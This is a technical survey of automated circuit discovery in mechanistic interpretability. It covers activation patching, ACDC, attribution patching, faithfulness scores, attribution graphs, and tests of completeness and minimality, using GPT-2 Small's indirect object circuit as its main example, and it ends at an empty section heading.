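# What an automated search for mechanisms can conclude from a partial result or from none

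## How an automated search for a mechanism works and what it can return

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. People choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to examine the inside of the trained network. They first did this by hand, but in the last few years they have automated much of the search. Pruning algorithms delete connections and keep the ones a behaviour seems to need. More recently, researchers have also used agents, which are language models that propose hypotheses about a network, run experiments on it and write up the conclusion.

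These searches often return a mechanism that accounts for only part of the behaviour, and sometimes they return nothing. It is easy to conclude too much from either result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field and its use for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. How much a researcher can conclude depends on what the search did to the network and on the exact claim the researcher wants to make.

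### The network as a graph

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. Between these two steps, the model processes the text through layers of attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at each position separately. Every component reads from a shared running sum, the residual stream, and adds its output back to it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model on which researchers have tested many of these methods, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

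The stream is a sum, so a component's output stays available to every later component. Researchers can draw the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks, with an edge from each component to each later one that reads its output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. An analyst can also use a finer graph, with a node for every neuron or every token position. The choice of graph limits what a search can find, because it can return only parts of the graph it started from.

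A circuit is a subset of these components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Everything else in the model is the circuit's complement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define "circuit" operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. Which subgraph qualifies depends on how the analyst draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the recovery. That definition does not imply that a behaviour has exactly one circuit, or a small one.

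### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) supplies the field's stock example, a task it named indirect object identification. The model should continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper measures performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, so it isolates the choice between Mary and John from the model's general tendency to predict a name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 Small averaged a logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time, though it gave that name an average probability of only 49%.

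A short procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that seem to carry it out. Some detect the repeated name. Others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), turn attention away from it, and "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Their own tests of this circuit left gaps in the account. They also found two kinds of head that complicate any search. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Backup name movers do not normally copy the name, but start doing so when an experimenter disables the regular name movers.

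### Patching and ablation

Researchers find out what a component does by interfering with it, usually with activation patching, which replaces an internal signal (an activation) in one run of the model with the signal from another run. They first run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted prompt that resembles it but lacks the feature of interest, saving the activations from both. They then run one of the prompts again with a chosen activation swapped in from the other.

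*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the swap determines what the experiment can show. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) shows whether the behaviour breaks without the original signal. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising) shows whether that signal is enough to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, noising A alone has no effect because B still produces the output, and a researcher who only noised them one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

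Removing the information a component carries is called ablation, and there are three common ways of doing it.

- Zero ablation sets the signal to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, however, and later components may rely on the signal's usual level. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the signal's average over a reference set of prompts. This wipes out what varies across the set and preserves what is constant. If every reference sentence has a name in a certain place, the fact that a name belongs there survives and only the identity of the name disappears.
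- Resampling substitutes the signal's value on another input, usually the corrupted prompt. Its defenders argue that zeros and averages push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

The choice of what replaces a model's activations can decide whether a search succeeds. Conmy and colleagues tested their method on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. The method did poorly when it replaced activations with resampled ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zeros.

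The choice of corrupted prompt matters just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Germany". Patching from a prompt about Joe Biden will reveal components that handle the difference between the two people. It won't reveal the components that register that the answer should be a country, even though they are still active, because both prompts call for a country.

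### ACDC: pruning edge by edge

Finding a circuit by hand means repeating such experiments many times. Conmy and colleagues divided the work into three steps: choosing a behaviour, with prompts and a metric; choosing the graph's level of detail; and patching until nothing more can be removed. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation. Begin with the whole graph as the candidate circuit.
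2. Go to the output node and take one of the edges that lead into it. Replace the signal on that edge with its corrupted value and run the model on the clean prompts.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's. The default metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. If cutting the edge raises the divergence by less than a preset threshold, τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
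4. Do the same for the other edges into that node, then for each earlier node in turn, back to the input. Whatever survives is the circuit.

ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges on a task where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier manual work had already identified all 68.

Some of the algorithm's weaknesses follow from its design. The threshold τ limits the damage from each deletion but sets no useful limit on the total, so if a behaviour is spread thinly over a thousand edges, the algorithm can delete all of them, one by one, without any single deletion doing enough damage to reach τ. When two edges carry the same information, the algorithm removes whichever it tests first, because the other still supplies that information, and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found a case where the order of testing changed the result. They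 also report that ACDC missed the negative heads of the indirect object circuit when they used logit difference as the metric, and that with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. ACDC also tests each edge only once, whereas *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a more exhaustive procedure that repeatedly tests the remaining components until it can remove none of them without violating a faithfulness condition.

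### Attribution patching: estimating instead of testing

The other difficulty is cost. ACDC needs a fresh run of the model for every edge, which Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, consider intractable for larger models. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply it to edges. Write *L* for the metric, and *e* for the signal on an edge. The effect of corrupting the edge is then roughly

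(*e*_corrupted − *e*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*,

that is, the change in the signal times the rate at which the metric responds to it, with the rate taken at the clean value. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, yields that rate for every edge at once. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore score the whole graph, and the analyst keeps the *k* edges with the largest scores, positive or negative. KL divergence won't serve as the metric here. In the intact model it sits at its minimum, where every gradient is zero, so researchers use a task metric such as logit difference.

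The estimate treats a curve as a straight line, so it can be inaccurate. Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between the estimated and true effects on one task. The method still matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. They advise using it first and then running ACDC on what is left. A later variant, EAP-IG, takes gradients at several points between the two values of the signal rather than at one, and is now widely used.

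Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, show what a current search looks like from start to finish. They wanted to know how models decide that "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person and "The victim was blinded by the" for a thing. They kept only the prompt pairs that each model got right, a little under half, ranked the edges with EAP-IG, and tried larger and larger circuits until one reached 85% faithfulness. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the complement is ablated. Here it is the fraction

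(*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_clean − *m*_corrupted),

where *m* is the average logit difference between animate and inanimate nouns. If the full model scores 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 3 is 75% faithful and leaves an unexplained remainder of 25%. One of the four models, Qwen 3 4B, needed 1.74% of its edges to reach the target, and the other three needed between 7% and 13%. Random sets of edges of the same size fell short by more than 85 percentage points in every model.

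### The research agent's loop

A pruning algorithm returns a diagram, and people then have to work out what its parts do. Research agents mostly start at that point. The agents in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) both start from a circuit that somebody has already found.

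The agent begins by observing a component, for instance by printing which words an attention head attends to, or by projecting an intermediate state onto the vocabulary to see which word scores highest. It then proposes one or more hypotheses about the component's role and tests them by intervening, typically by writing code that patches or ablates the component on prompts where the hypothesis makes a definite prediction. If the prediction fails, the agent revises the hypothesis and starts another round. It stops when it declares a final answer or runs out of allotted rounds. Unlike ACDC, which applies one fixed test to every edge, the agent designs its own tests and reports the results in prose, so a reader has to check whether each test could have refuted the hypothesis.

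### What comes back

Searches of either kind can end in five ways.

- The search returns a small circuit whose score meets the target, as in the animacy study.
- It returns a partial circuit, which reproduces some of the behaviour and leaves a sizeable remainder. How much remainder to accept is a matter of trade. Heimersheim and Nanda find 80% of performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.
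- It returns a candidate that then fails a test. An agent's hypothesis may make a wrong prediction, or a circuit with a good score may fail a stricter check. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put four published circuits from trained transformers through three strict tests, and none passed all three.
- It finds no circuit above the threshold. ACDC may delete everything at the chosen τ, or a search over circuit sizes may reach its target only when the "circuit" has become most of the model.
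- The budget runs out first. Khan and colleagues allow three rounds per component, after which their agent moves on and keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, although no experiment has supported it.

A search that ran to completion and one that ran out of money or time can look identical in a summary table. The table should distinguish them, because the completed search has at least tested the candidates it set out to test, while the other has left some unexamined.

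### Four claims, and the evidence for each

It is easy to draw a conclusion that one of these outcomes doesn't support. The four claims to distinguish are that certain components matter to a behaviour, that they suffice for it, that the model uses nothing else for it, and that the model has no mechanism of the kind sought.

Noising can show that components matter: if ablating them in an otherwise intact model hurts the behaviour, they were contributing to it. Unchanged behaviour is much weaker evidence that they don't matter, because another component may have made up for the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components made up about 70% of the missing effect. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where testing the MLP blocks one at a time would have suggested that none after the first mattered. The model did well on the indirect object task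 when any one of these later blocks was removed, but could not do it at all when they were all removed together.

A test of sufficiency does the reverse, keeping the circuit and ablating the rest of the network. A faithfulness score measures sufficiency in this way. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, point out that necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. A circuit that performs one indispensable step is necessary but not sufficient, while one of two redundant circuits is sufficient but not necessary. A sufficiency result also depends on the set-up, because anything the corrupted prompts share with the clean ones stays in the network and may help the circuit. A claim of sufficiency can therefore be interpreted only alongside its baseline, tolerance and search budget, as *ApproxBrain* (2026) concludes for networks modelled on the wiring of nervous systems.

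To check that the model uses nothing outside the circuit, one has to test the circuit's complement, which is the rest of the model. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes scoring both the circuit and its complement as standard practice. Shi and colleagues also check whether the complement's performance is still statistically related to the full model's. A complement that still does the task proves that the circuit left something out, but the circuit may be incomplete even if its complement fails. Suppose a behaviour requires S together with either A or B, roughly as the S-inhibition heads work with either the name movers or their backups. The circuit made up of S and A is sufficient, and its complement, which contains B, fails because it lacks S. The circuit therefore passes both tests even though it omits B. Only ablating A while leaving S intact would reveal the omission, and in general nobody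 knows in advance which combination to try. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and so about 2 × 10^43 sets of heads to ablate, which is why Chang and Bergen call full completeness often intractable to test and suggest settling for necessity and sufficiency.

No single intervention shows that a model lacks a mechanism. A search that finds nothing can provide a null result and evidence of its sensitivity, which is the probability that it would have found a mechanism of a stated kind and size if one existed. Bayat Makou and colleagues give a good example of how to report this. They looked for signs that language models copy rare and common words by different computations, and found no reliable ones. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The same pipeline detected the difference in these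 transformers. They also calculated that their main test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and could have missed smaller ones. Their negative claim covers connections between whole components. The model might still separate rare words from common ones by token position or by features inside a component.

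## The view that a score tells how much has been explained

When a search returns a circuit that reproduces part of a behaviour, researchers usually report that part as a percentage and treat it as the amount explained. There is a good case for doing so. A complete account of a network would be as long as the network, so any account a person can follow is an approximation, and it is better to state the size of the error than to pretend there is none. A pass-or-fail standard would also lose information. With a target of 85%, a circuit that recovers 84% of a behaviour would fail just as one that recovers 4% would.

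Scores also let researchers compare search methods over many tasks. Earlier work mostly judged a method by overlap, meaning how much of a published circuit it found again. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, which introduced EAP-IG, argue that overlap is the wrong test. Circuits from EAP-IG and from plain attribution patching both overlapped heavily with the published circuits, but those from EAP-IG were more faithful. They say that faithfulness justifies studying a circuit in place of the whole model, because a circuit that behaves differently from the model can mislead anyone who studies it. They aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, or roughly 325 to 650 edges in GPT-2 Small.

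Anthropic's interpretability team holds a more cautious version of the view. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) score their explanations in several ways and use the scores to track improvements and flag prompts on which their method does badly. But they don't treat the scores as fundamental quantities, and doubt that one number could measure how well an explanation describes a model. Part of the difficulty is that reported percentages are fractions of different things.

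### Logit difference recovered

The simplest score compares the circuit's performance with the full model's. In the notation of *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference, *F*(*C*) is the circuit's, and a circuit is faithful if |*F*(*C*) − *F*(*M*)| is small. The raw fraction recovered is *F*(*C*)/*F*(*M*). Wang and colleagues reported such a fraction, 87%, for the indirect object circuit.

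Hanna and colleagues use the normalised score, as the animacy study did. This score is the fraction of the performance gap between the fully ablated model and the intact model that the circuit recovers.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the ablated baseline 0.5 and the circuit 3.2. The raw score is 3.2/4.0, or 80%. The normalised score subtracts the baseline from both values, giving 2.7/3.5, or 77%. The raw score is higher because it includes the baseline's 0.5, so even an empty circuit would score 12.5%. The two scores are close only because the baseline is low. If the baseline were 2.4, the circuit's raw score would still be 80%, but its normalised score would be 50%.

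### Why 80% of the score is not 80% of the mechanism

Both figures measure an output. A mechanism consists of parts and steps, and a logit difference of a given size does not correspond to a fixed number of them.

Leaving out components that lower performance can raise a circuit's score while making it a worse account of the model. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the negative name movers are heads that make the right answer less likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that contributions add up, the baseline is zero, and the name movers contribute +6 and the negative heads −2, for a total of 4. A circuit with all the name movers and no negative heads scores 150%. A circuit with just over half of the name movers' contribution and no negative heads scores 80%, although it lacks nearly half of one group and all of the other. Hanna and colleagues faced this problem when choosing how to select edges, and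 they rank edges by the absolute size of their scores. They note that taking the highest positive scores instead would have produced circuits that perform better but omit components that matter because they lower performance.

A score can also understate how much has been explained. If a behaviour needs three steps and a researcher has fully identified the first two but none of the third, the circuit may score close to zero, though most of the mechanism is known. An average score can hide differences between prompts. A mean of 80% might come from a circuit that does four-fifths of the job on every prompt, or from one that does the whole job on four-fifths of the prompts and nothing on the others. The second circuit probably lacks an entire mechanism for some type of prompt.

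Then there is the question of size. The whole network is a perfectly faithful circuit for everything it does, so a faithfulness score means little unless the size of the circuit comes with it. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025 to rank search methods on a common set of models and tasks, builds size into its metrics. Let *f*(*k*) be the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share *k* of the edges. MIB then computes two areas:

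- circuit performance ratio, CPR = ∫₀¹ *f*(*k*) d*k*, where higher is better;
- circuit–model distance, CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*, where lower is better.

A method does well on CPR if its small circuits score highly on the task, and on CMD if its circuits perform about as well as the full model. A circuit that scores 150% because it omits the negative heads improves CPR and worsens CMD. CMD is the better measure for someone who wants to know how the model works. But both areas rank methods, and neither measures how much of the mechanism a particular circuit contains.

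A score also depends on which part of the output it covers. Logit difference compares two of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimate the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full output. They find that a small subgraph, made up mostly of components in early layers, can reconstruct the head of the distribution (the few most probable next tokens). That subgraph could score as a nearly full account of the computation on a metric confined to those tokens, but might score lower on one that also covered less probable tokens.

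### Loss recovered in causal scrubbing

The scores so far apply to a set of components, whatever anyone believes those components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the belief. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the network computes. If a certain head registers only whether a name has occurred before, then replacing its activation with the one from any other text that agrees on that point should change nothing that matters. The method makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits and measures the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. The score is

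loss recovered = (*L*_baseline − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_baseline − *L*_model).

The baseline can be the loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random among the inputs. If the model's loss is 2.0, the baseline 6.0 and the scrubbed model's 3.0, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the loss, meaning 75% of the model's advantage over guessing without using the input.

A high score is harder to get than a high faithfulness score, because a circuit with the right heads will still fail if the researcher has misdescribed them. But the score has the same loophole. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no replacements, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything.

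### Variance explained by a reconstruction

Attention heads and MLP blocks each do many unrelated jobs, so researchers often look for smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as the sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it approximates the block's computation as well as its result. In both cases, the score measures how closely the sum of features matches the real activation or output.

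Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who trained transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1, define the error as

nMSE = E‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² / (Σ_j Var(*y*_j) + ε),

where *y* is the MLP block's output, *ŷ* the transcoder's prediction and ε a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. One minus this error is, near enough, the fraction of variance explained. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, also report an "nMSE", but they divide by E‖*x*‖², the mean squared length of the activation. That quantity equals the variance plus the squared length of the average activation, and so can be much larger. If the average has a squared length of 9 and the variance is 1, a squared error of 0.5 is 50% by the first definition and 5% by the second. The same reconstruction explains either half of the signal or 95%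 of it.

A reconstruction can also explain nearly all the variance and still lose the behaviour. Variance weights each direction by how much the activation fluctuates along it, but later layers may depend on a direction with very little fluctuation. For example, an activation might have 95% of its variance in directions that later layers ignore and 5% in the one that separates "Mary" from "John". A dictionary that captures only the 95% would have an excellent score, but replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction would reduce the logit difference to zero.

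Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer, on an 18-layer language model. The largest had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When they replaced all the model's MLP blocks with it, the most probable next token matched the original model's on only 50% of the test prompts. They had made the test fairly hard by keeping only prompts that the model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, nobody could have inferred so low a match rate from the reconstruction error alone. One cause is that errors compound, because each replaced layer works on input that the earlier replacements have already distorted.

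The choice of signal to reconstruct also matters. Der and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. Its error on individual tokens is 1.799, worse than the 1 it would score by predicting zero everywhere. An ordinary autoencoder trained on tokens has an error of 0.162. They then ran both on a reply that gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the correct answer is 88. The turn-level autoencoder produced a feature for wrong answers to exactly this kind of puzzle. The token-level one produced features for digits and arithmetic, but none that indicated a mistake. Der and colleagues picked the example for its contrast, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an autoencoder can account for 84% of the signal and still miss the most important fact about a reply, in this case that the answer was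 wrong.

### The two scores of an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use their transcoders to draw attribution graphs, each of which traces how the model arrived at one token on one prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Because the graph includes the error nodes, it reproduces the model's output exactly, and an ordinary faithfulness score would always be 100%. The team instead measures how much of the influence on the output comes from features and how much from errors.

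To find out, they take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the weights so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. With the rescaled weights in a matrix *A*, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is given by

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

Error nodes receive no input, so if one follows the influence on an output back to its source, it always ends at an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share that ends at input tokens:

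replacement score = Σ_e *B*_(t,e), summed over the input tokens *e*, for the output *t*.

The completeness score is more lenient. It takes each node *v*, finds the share *a*_v of its direct input that comes from error nodes, and averages what remains, weighting each node by its influence *w*_v on the output:

completeness score = Σ_v *w*_v (1 − *a*_v) / Σ_v *w*_v.

The completeness score gives partial credit for a path with one unexplained input, whereas the replacement score gives no credit for anything that flows in at that point. The completeness score does not measure whether the graph includes everything the model uses. For one example prompt, a graph built from cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

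The two graphs look equally good on one score and very different on the other, mostly because the explained fractions multiply along a path. If every node took 80% of its input from explained sources, a path of two steps would be 64% explained, one of three steps 51% and one of four steps 41%. Graphs from single-layer transcoders tend to have longer paths. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 steps for these graphs and 2.3 for graphs from cross-layer transcoders.

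The scores also fall as the analyst prunes the graph to make it readable. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 for a graph of 236 nodes, 0.70 for one of 55 nodes and 0.58 for one of 27. The diagrams in the paper are even smaller. The team doesn't score them because they omit uninteresting but necessary features, such as one that indicates that the prompt is a maths problem. A reported score therefore describes a larger graph than the diagram most readers look at.

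Some of what the graphs omit doesn't lower either score. The method holds the model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For example, given a text about visiting "Aunt Sally" that breaks off at a second "Aunt", a model completes the name by looking back for the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph omits that step and shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier and that this made "Sally" likely. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this type, but the scores don't count the omission because a fixed attention pattern is not an error node.

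### Small denominators

All these scores are ratios, so they become unstable when the denominator is small. If the ablated baseline in the worked example were 3.9 instead of 0.5, the circuit's normalised score would be (3.2 − 3.9)/(4.0 − 3.9), or −700%, and a change of 0.1 in its logit difference would move the score by 100 percentage points. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that marks the score as invalid when the gap between clean and corrupted performance is close to zero.

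Attribution graphs have the same weakness, though it is harder to see. In the image-model graphs of Mazur and colleagues, the contributions to a feature sum exactly to its input, apart from a constant, until the analyst prunes the graph. The discrepancy that pruning introduces measures what the graph has lost. Their default pruning removes more than half of the nodes and about nine-tenths of the edges, and adds about 4 percentage points of relative error on average. But this error is relative to the total, which can be small even when the individual contributions are large. If a feature receives +10 from some sources and −9 from others, the total is 1. Pruning away a net 0.5 is then an error of 50% relative to the total, but less than 3% relative to the 19 units of positive and negative influence combined. Two image models whose graphs lose equal amounts could therefore have very different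 relative errors merely because positive and negative contributions cancel more in one of them.

### What a partial account is good for

The most practical argument for partial explanation is that people can use it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that traces the neurons behind an output, groups those with similar roles and has a language model describe each group. It discards any neuron that contributes less than 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely tokens, so its circuits are partial by design. The researchers used it on a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training) that led Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. The pipeline found groups of neurons responsible for this behaviour, and the researchers could use them to steer it, which may be all a developer needs to fix the fault.

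Arora and colleagues used graded scores in building the pipeline, rating each description by how well a second language model could predict the neurons' behaviour from it. On a test set about state capitals, the automatic descriptions of what the neurons respond to were about as good as human ones (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779), and those of the neurons' effects on the output were better (0.812 against 0.648). But the jailbreak result is convincing because the intervention worked, and it would be as convincing if nobody had computed what fraction of the model's output the circuit reproduced. The usefulness of a partial account gives us more reason to value it than to believe the percentage attached to it.

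The unexplained part matters more for monitoring. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. A dictionary trained on ordinary text reconstructs odd inputs worst, and someone watching for misuse most needs to understand those inputs. An average score over ordinary text gives little assurance about them.

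In 2025 the same team reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried, and the cases it published were successes. A single graph's replacement and completeness scores can't show how often the method succeeds across prompts.

The two best-known industrial teams have since moved away from full explanation as a near-term aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's group had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems on the way to safe advanced AI, using empirical feedback to measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account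 had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey adds that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Both changes fit the view that partial understanding is worth having, but they don't support reading a score as the share of the mechanism understood. A team that judges its tools by whether they catch misbehaviour also has less need of such a score.

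### A panel in place of a number

Seth and colleagues keep graded scores but give up on having only one. CircuitKIT runs six checks on a circuit:

- how much of the behaviour survives when the complement carries corrupted signals;
- how much survives when the complement is ablated outright;
- whether the search finds a similar circuit on a fresh sample of prompts;
- whether the score holds up when the prompts are reworded or corrupted differently;
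- whether the circuit beats random and weight-based selections of the same size;
- whether it also works on a related task.

Their results show that one score isn't enough. In one run on the indirect object task, a 46-component circuit from GPT-2 Small scored 0.97 on the first check and 0.33 on the second. A paper could have reported either score as "faithfulness", and scores depend heavily on how the ablation is done. On the same task in Gemma-2-2B, a circuit that scored a perfect 1.00 on the first check performed only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of equal size, so its perfect score is much less impressive.

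Another comparison by Seth and colleagues complicates Hanna and colleagues' argument against overlap. A search method called contextual decomposition, which follows the relevant part of each signal forward through the network, returned a circuit for the indirect object task that scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the first two checks. Twelve of its fifteen highest-ranked components were MLP blocks, and none of the other three was among the heads in the published circuit. The published circuit includes only heads, so MLP blocks could not count toward the overlap, and the zero overlap doesn't prove the new circuit wrong. But two very different selections can both score high, and Seth and colleagues could see this only because they reported overlap alongside faithfulness.

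CircuitKIT does not combine its six checks into a verdict, so the researcher has to decide what to conclude when they disagree. All six measure how well the circuit performs, and none tests whether the rest of the model can do the task with the circuit removed. A circuit could therefore pass every check even if the model had a second way of producing the same behaviour.

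## The view that a circuit must also be tested for what it leaves out

Suppose a model has two separate paths that produce the same behaviour. Both are active on every prompt, and either would be enough. A circuit that contains only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so it is 100% faithful even though it leaves out half of the mechanism. A search that rewards small circuits will select it over the circuit that contains both paths. Wang and colleagues use this case, in which two identical paths feed an OR operation, to argue that faithfulness can't be the only test of a circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a theorem about such cases. Under certain linearity assumptions, if two sets of edges with little overlap contribute almost equally to the output, both are faithful circuits for the task. The theorem assumes the redundancy, so it doesn't show how often real models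 have any.

### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues propose damaging the circuit and the model in the same way and checking that they suffer equally. Write *M* for the model, *C* for the circuit, and *C*∖*K* for the circuit with the components in *K* ablated. As before, *F* is the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

|*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)|

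is small for every subset *K* of *C*.

In the OR case, suppose the circuit contains only the first path, and *K* is that whole path. Ablating *K* empties the circuit, so its logit difference is about zero. The model still has the second path and does the task as well as before. If the model's logit difference is 4, the incompleteness score is also 4. If the circuit contains both paths, the same ablation leaves the second path in both the circuit and the model, and the incompleteness score is zero.

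The whole model is trivially complete, so a second criterion has to limit the circuit's size. A circuit is minimal if, for every component *v*, there is some set *K* of its other components for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large. This means that removing *v* must have a large effect at least when *K* is already missing. Removing *K* first is important in the OR case, where removing part of one path changes nothing while the other path is working. A test that removed one component at a time would therefore reject every component, but each one passes when *K* is the other path.

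### How the indirect object circuit fared

The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit fall into seven classes. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it, averaging over similar sentences with three different names to remove the information that one name occurs twice. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

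Wang and colleagues already had reason to doubt that such a figure was enough. While still looking for the circuit, they had ablated all three name mover heads at once to check for copies they might have missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the correct name. The researchers added the eight with the largest effects to the circuit as backup name movers, though they acknowledge that this cut-off was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the regular name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two attend mainly to the subject of the sentence.

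They then tested the finished circuit for completeness, choosing *K* in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads both gave small incompleteness scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which built up *K* one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the share recovered is a coincidence). These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the heads had in common. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, they found a *K* that gave the head an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, although that is a low bar.

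Wang and colleagues also built a naïve circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, so by faithfulness alone it was better than the full circuit. Random and class ablations easily showed that it was incomplete. For example, when the name movers are removed, the naïve circuit has no heads left to write the name, while the model still has its backups. Under the greedy search, however, the two circuits did about equally badly. Adding the backup and negative heads had fixed the failures that the researchers knew how to look for, but the full circuit still had others.

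An incomplete account can still make good predictions. If GPT-2 Small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that did this, and the model gave the wrong name the higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. Inserting a sentence that mentioned the already repeated name once more did not raise the error rate (0.4%). They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

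### Backup components and self-repair

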